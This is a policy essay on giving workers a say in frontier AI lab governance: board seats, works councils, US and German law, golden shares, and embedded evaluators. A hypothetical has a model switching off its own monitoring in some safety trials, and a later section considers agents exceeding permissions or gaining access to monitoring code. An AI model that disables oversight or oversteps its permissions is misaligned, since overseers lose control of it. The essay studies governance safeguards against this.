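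Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, from 2026, would take half the stock of each large AI company and put it in a public fund. Seven commissioners would vote those shares and could use them to oppose harmful decisions. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, the commission would also choose the fund's representatives on each company's board. One commissioner would represent labor and another would be an expert in AI safety. The president would nominate all seven, so lab employees would not elect anyone.

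Spain's government set up the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, which produced the booklet *Towards a Right to Shape AI* for a conference at Oxford in June 2026. The booklet proposes that workers hold a third of the board seats in firms with 50 to 1,000 employees and half in larger ones. It would also let works councils veto AI systems that affect how employees work. In a multinational, the board and the European Works Council would each have to approve such a system by majority vote. These rules are for any employer that uses AI, but another proposal would affect the labs directly by requiring them to identify the people around the world who label data and moderate content for them, as a step toward giving those people representation.

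The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, written for companies that train and deploy frontier models, suggests worker-run committees with a say in decisions that managers usually make. The committees would include support staff as well as elite engineers. A separate council of experts and members of the public might hold a board seat. An outside organization could hold a "golden share", which would let it stop the company in a few specified situations. All of this would be voluntary, and *Shared Code* doesn't specify how many seats workers would get. It also warns that employees with a lot of money at stake may not act in the public interest.

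*Lifting Labor's Voice* (Strine, Kovvali and Williams, 2022) argues that reformers have not dealt with the difficulties of adding worker directors in the United States, and recommends broader reforms now and board seats later. Leo Strine was chief justice of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. This slower route is sensible for most companies, but a lab's staff could lose much of their leverage to automation before they got board seats.

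| Proposal | Who chooses | What they get | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable Capitalism Act | Employees and contractors, but not managers | At least two fifths of directors | Companies with over $1 billion in receipts |
| Reward Work Act | Employees | At least a third of directors | Listed companies |
| Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff | Workers | At least 45 percent of directors | Large companies, especially as users of AI |
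| International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work | Workers, eventually including outsourced ones | A third or half of directors, and a veto over AI at work | Employers that use AI, with one rule on the labs' data workers |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Workers and members of the public | Committees and councils, with no fixed share of seats | Frontier AI labs |
| Strine and colleagues | Still to be settled | Broader reforms first, board seats later | American companies in general |

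### A disputed release on a 12-seat board

Suppose a lab has 12 directors with one vote each. Its new model switched off its own monitoring in 3 of 200 safety trials. The lab's engineers blame a flaw in the test, but an outside tester thinks the behavior was real. Management wants to release the model next week.

On a board of 12, a third of the seats gives workers four directors. Warren's minimum of two fifths comes to 4.8 seats, so it would give them five. Sanders's 45 percent comes to 5.4 seats, which rounds up to six, the same as half. On a board of 20, 45 percent would be nine seats and half would be ten.

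The number of votes needed to stop a release also depends on the lab's rules. If management needs the board's approval, it must win seven votes, so six opponents can stop the release. If management may go ahead unless the board objects, the opponents need seven votes.

| Workers' share | Worker directors | Allies needed if the board must approve the release | Allies needed if the board must act to stop it |
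|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Two fifths | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 45 percent or half | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Worker directors can't block the release of an AI model if the board never votes on releases. Requiring the board's approval would therefore help workers as much as adding another worker seat, but none of the proposals for worker directors would require it for AI models.

Suppose the board must approve the release, all the worker directors oppose it, and the outside tester has convinced one other director. With four worker seats, the release passes 7 to 5. With five, the vote is 6 to 6 and the release fails. With six, the opponents have a 7 to 5 majority and can also order new tests. A casting vote for management's side, like the one in German law, would turn the 6 to 6 tie into approval. American law lets a company's charter give one director extra votes, so a lab that had to accept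 worker directors might add such a rule.

Worker votes can also lead to the release of a model that the other directors would have blocked. Suppose a board has four worker directors and eight others, who vote 5 to 3 against a release. If all four worker directors support it, because they trust the engineers or because the launch would raise the value of their shares, it passes 7 to 5.

Warren's bill would have reduced this temptation slightly by barring directors, including worker directors, from selling newly acquired company stock for five years. A worker director could not have sold those shares just after a launch, and would have lost money if the model caused a disaster a year later. But that director would also have depended on the share price for longer.

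### Who appoints the other directors

At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have kept control through shares with ten votes each. A founder with that much voting power can replace directors. In the 6 to 6 vote, the five worker directors relied on one ally, whom the founder could replace at the next shareholders' meeting before bringing the model back to the board. The founder could not replace the worker directors if only workers could elect and remove them. Six worker directors would not need an ally, so a sixth worker seat is especially valuable at a company that a founder controls.

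Anthropic's governance is more complicated. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the company's stock market filing created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the founders together hold a majority in general shareholder votes, but the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. The trust is supposed to keep the company to its public mission. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that pressure for profits will test that mission once the company is listed.

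Worker seats could weaken such a trust. Suppose it elects seven of 12 directors and a new law gives workers four seats. If the trust keeps its seven, ordinary shareholders get one, and the trust's directors can still win any vote if they agree. But the law might let the trust elect only a majority of the remaining eight. The trust would then have five seats, the workers four and the shareholders three, so workers and shareholders could together vote to release a model that the trust's directors wanted to hold back. If workers had half the seats, the trust could not have a majority however the law divided the rest.

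How much this would reduce safety depends on how much the trust protects it now. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Anthropic's employees may therefore already have some formal power as shareholders, but an engineer with a lot of stock has far more of it than a recruiter with a little.

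A nonprofit technically controls OpenAI. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release. Worker directors who lost a vote on the company's board could appeal to that committee but would not be members of it. One elected seat on the safety committee could therefore give workers more oversight than several seats on the company's board.

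### AI agents in the research team

A works council would have more grounds to act inside the lab. For example, a frontier lab with a 400-employee research office in Munich might want its newest model to plan experiments, write the code and start small training runs, while the researchers mostly check the results. The system would record which of its suggestions each researcher accepts.

Like the insurer in the example, the lab would have to consult the council during planning, get its consent to the record and negotiate over any large job losses. If the researchers' skills no longer matched their new tasks, the council would also have a say in their retraining. The conciliation committee would settle any dispute.

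A determined council could make its consent to the record conditional on safer internal deployment. It could ask that a named person approve each training run before the agent starts it, that any researcher be free to pause the agent without penalty, and that the lab report every case in which the agent exceeded its permissions. These terms would also protect researchers, who might otherwise be blamed for a run that nobody had checked. But the conciliation committee might not impose them, so the council would be relying on the lab's wish to start using the agent soon.

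The council would also need a rule for which updates require consultation, since the model would change too often for a proper consultation each time. The agreement could require consultation whenever the agent gets a new permission, such as access to the code that monitors it or the ability to instruct other agents. This would give the council a clear trigger and focus its attention on the changes most likely to be dangerous.

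The biggest weakness is geographical. If the Munich council refused consent, researchers there would work without the agent, but their colleagues in San Francisco would keep using it, and it could do just as much harm by tampering with a training run from there. The council would have protected its members' working conditions and perhaps learned something important about the agent, but it would not have stopped the deployment.

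### Why public release falls outside

A works council's strongest powers cover what happens to employees at work, such as their hours, their conduct and how closely their employer monitors them. Releasing a model to the public mainly changes what customers can do. Even if the model is helping someone attack a hospital, a researcher in Munich may have the same tasks, manager and hours as before the launch.

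The veto proposed by the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work has much the same limit. It would apply to AI in customer service and production, but only to systems that a company introduces into its own workplace. A lab's support staff could have a say over the chatbot that helps them answer customers, but the veto would not cover the lab's decision to sell the same chatbot to the public.

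German works councils have some indirect influence through overtime, because an employer generally needs their consent to it and a big launch may require engineers to work through the weekend. A council could withhold consent until the lab agreed to repeat a safety test. The lab could then go to the conciliation committee, which would rule on the overtime but not on the model, or have its American engineers do the work.

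A lab that wanted its staff to have a say over releases would have to provide it separately, for example through board seats. The Roosevelt Institute (2020) argued for board seats partly because worker directors would take part in decisions that unions cannot influence through bargaining. This slightly overstates the problem, since American employers are legally free to bargain over a product, though few would agree to.

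Workers could also hold a golden share, which would not require them to win a majority on the board. The lab could issue a single share to an elected staff body and attach one power to it, such as a veto over releasing any model that fails a named test. Management would probably be more willing to accept a veto this narrow. The condition would be hard to write, however. If a release were disputed, management would say that the test was flawed and that the model had therefore not failed it, so the share would also need an arbiter.

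### The American ban on company-run committees

A lab in California could not simply copy the Munich council, because Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids an employer to dominate or support a labor organization. That term includes any committee in which employees take part and which exists at least partly to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or working conditions. Congress passed the ban in 1935 because many companies had created unions they controlled to keep independent ones out.

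The ban also applies to well-meaning employers. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against Electromation, an Indiana maker of electrical parts, which had set up joint committees of employees and managers to discuss matters such as absences and pay. Volkswagen ran into the same problem when it wanted a works council for its plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The usual legal advice was that the workers needed a union first. In 2014 they voted against one by 712 to 626, and the plant did not get its council.

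A council on internal deployment would probably count as a labor organization, because it would discuss monitoring, workloads and job losses. If Anthropic created such a council, wrote its rules and paid its costs, the Board could order the company to disband it. A staff committee that dealt only with whether a model was safe to release would probably be lawful, because it would not discuss working conditions. A lab therefore has the most freedom under American law to create a committee on public release, where a German works council has the least power.

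The limits would be awkward in practice. A release committee might hear that a model failed its tests because exhausted engineers had rushed them. If the committee then asked management to change the engineers' hours, it would be discussing working conditions, and the committee could become unlawful. The lab might avoid this by giving the committee the final decision on releases instead of having it negotiate with management. But its members could then count as managers and lose their legal protection.

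Employees can avoid the ban by forming a union or an independent association that they fund themselves. American Compass' *A proposal for improving labor-management relations in the workplace* instead recommends new legal channels for workers' voice, because the think tank considers the existing ones inadequate. In a later brief, American Compass (2023) would require a company that creates a nonunion body to also give workers a board seat, as evidence that it is not just trying to defuse their complaints. The condition is a good one, but a single seat would give workers little protection, because on a 12-seat board that director would need five allies to block a release.

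### The German exemption for science

Worker representatives at a lab in Germany would face a different obstacle, because mainly scientific companies are exempt from the laws on worker directors. These companies are only partly exempt from the Works Constitution Act, so their employees can still elect a works council. But when the company makes major changes, the council can mostly negotiate only over compensation. Its other rights do not apply where they conflict with the company's scientific purpose.

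The exemption makes sense for an independent research institute, where a works council should not, for example, be able to choose which theory a physicist tests. The exemption fits a frontier lab badly because the lab's research produces what the lab sells.

A lab might still get some benefit from the exemption by employing its German researchers in one company and its sales staff in another, then arguing that the research company has no commercial purpose. A court could rule that research for a parent's products is commercial even if the subsidiary never deals with a customer. But the dispute might take years to settle, and in the meantime the researchers would not know which rights they had. A German law on worker representation at AI labs should therefore explicitly deny the exemption to any company that develops models for a commercial group.

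Even under the exemption, the lab would probably still need the Munich council's consent to keep the record of accepted suggestions, because recording how a researcher works is mainly a form of supervision. The lab could claim, however, that the data was part of an experiment.

### Offices in several countries

German laws on worker directors apply to German companies. If an American lab's German subsidiary grew large enough, workers could sit on the subsidiary's supervisory board, but that board would supervise only the subsidiary's managers. People in California would still make the lab's decisions on training and releasing models, and the German board could neither appoint nor dismiss them.

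Moving the headquarters to Germany would create the opposite problem. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could limit supervisory board elections at TUI, a travel company, to employees in Germany. TUI had about 10,000 employees there and almost 40,000 in other EU countries. If a German AI lab had a large American office, the researchers there could likewise have no vote in electing its worker directors.

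Staff can have a European Works Council only if their company has at least 1,000 employees in the EU, including at least 150 in each of two member states. A thousand employees would have been almost a fifth of the people LinkedIn listed at Anthropic in July 2026. Staff in London would not count because Britain has left the EU.

An American law would avoid much of this, because the labs' parent companies are American. Legislators would have to decide whether employees abroad could vote. If they could not, Google DeepMind's researchers in London could not vote for Alphabet's worker directors, although they work at the lab's headquarters. Even with a vote, they would be heavily outnumbered, because only about one in 19 of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees works at DeepMind. The worker directors might come from advertising or cloud sales and know little more about a new model than the other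 directors did.

### Who gets a vote

Warren's bill had an unusually wide electorate. It included interns, volunteers and independent contractors because the bill borrowed its definitions from antidiscrimination laws. Read literally, it even included job applicants, who might outnumber employees at a popular lab. Regulators would presumably have had to fix that definition.

The bill offered less to the people who rate a lab's model outputs, since many of them work for an outsourcing firm rather than as independent contractors. It also excluded management officials, using a definition from federal civil service law that covers people who influence their agency's policies. At an AI lab, this definition could disqualify a senior safety researcher whose advice management usually followed.

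The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work would count everyone whose work contributes to a company's product and who is subject to its decisions, whatever their contract says. It acknowledges that identifying these people would be "immensely difficult". Deciding how to weight their votes would also be hard. Suppose a lab has 6,000 full-time employees and 20,000 outsourced raters who each work five hours a week. If everyone has one vote, the raters hold 77 percent of the votes. If every 40 hours of weekly work counts as one vote, the raters have 2,500 votes, or about 29 percent.

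Weighting by hours seems fairer, and 29 percent would be enough to elect at least one director under a proportional system. A director from the raters could be useful because raters see many of a model's worst answers and few of them own shares in the lab. But they rarely see the results of the most sensitive tests. They could also lose their work if they annoyed the lab, so they would need at least as much protection from dismissal as the engineers. Warren's bill would have allowed a company to dismiss a worker director only for just cause, but that would not have stopped a lab from ending its contract with an outsourcing firm.

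Workers outside the lab, such as call center agents whose jobs a model might replace, would have no vote under any of these plans. The committee suggests that people who produce the data used in AI might count as workers of the company. But that group could include almost everyone who has ever written anything online, and an election among them would be close to a public vote. A seat for a council of experts and members of the public, as in the Collective Intelligence Project's plan, would be a simpler way to represent people outside the lab.

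### Secrets at a listed company

Worker directors at a lab would have to keep test results secret from most of the people who elected them, as their German counterparts already must. The duty is stricter at a publicly listed lab, where a failed safety test that delayed an important model could move the share price. A director who told colleagues about the failure could break insider trading law if those colleagues, many of whom would own shares, then sold them.

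Warren's bill would have given workers the same disclosures the company had to make to its shareholders. Most of those disclosures are already public, and they describe revenue and general risks in far more detail than the behavior of an unreleased model.

One solution is to let worker directors consult a few technical advisers from the staff who accept the same duty of secrecy and agree not to trade the company's shares. In the disputed release, the advisers could examine the logs of the 3 failed trials and tell the worker directors whether the engineers' explanation was plausible. The rest of the staff would still know nothing until after the vote, but their representatives would no longer have to rely on management's summary. For military contracts, the advisers might also need security clearance, which could let the government decide who advises the worker directors.

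### Evaluators inside the labs

Since late 2026, outsiders have had some of the access that elected staff would need. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto the METR staff's reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

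These evaluators have several advantages over elected staff. They test models for a living, whereas staff might elect a popular recruiter. Their salaries also do not depend on whether the next model sells. METR works with both companies, so it may notice when one of them takes a risk that the other avoids. Evaluators can also publish much of what they find, while a worker director would usually have to stay silent.

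The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can warn the public about a model but cannot stop its release. METR's access also comes from an agreement, not a law. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to go easy on the lab, though publishing a weak report would damage the evaluator's reputation.

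Elected staff could have the power the evaluators lack, through board votes or a right of consent. They would also know things that don't appear in test results, such as which safety team had lost half its people or whose warning a manager had ignored. Colleagues might tell them more than they would tell an outsider. If a release had to stop for reasons the company could not make public, employees might accept that more readily from people they had elected than OpenAI's staff accepted the board's decision in 2023.

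An agreement could combine the two. The evaluators would give an elected staff committee their full, unredacted report, and the committee could delay a release for 14 days. During that time, an arbiter whom both sides had chosen in advance would read the report and decide. In the disputed release, the arbiter, who would have no stake in the launch, would rule on whether the 3 failed trials revealed a real danger.

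The labs have already agreed to let evaluators in, so the power to delay would be harder to win than access. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.
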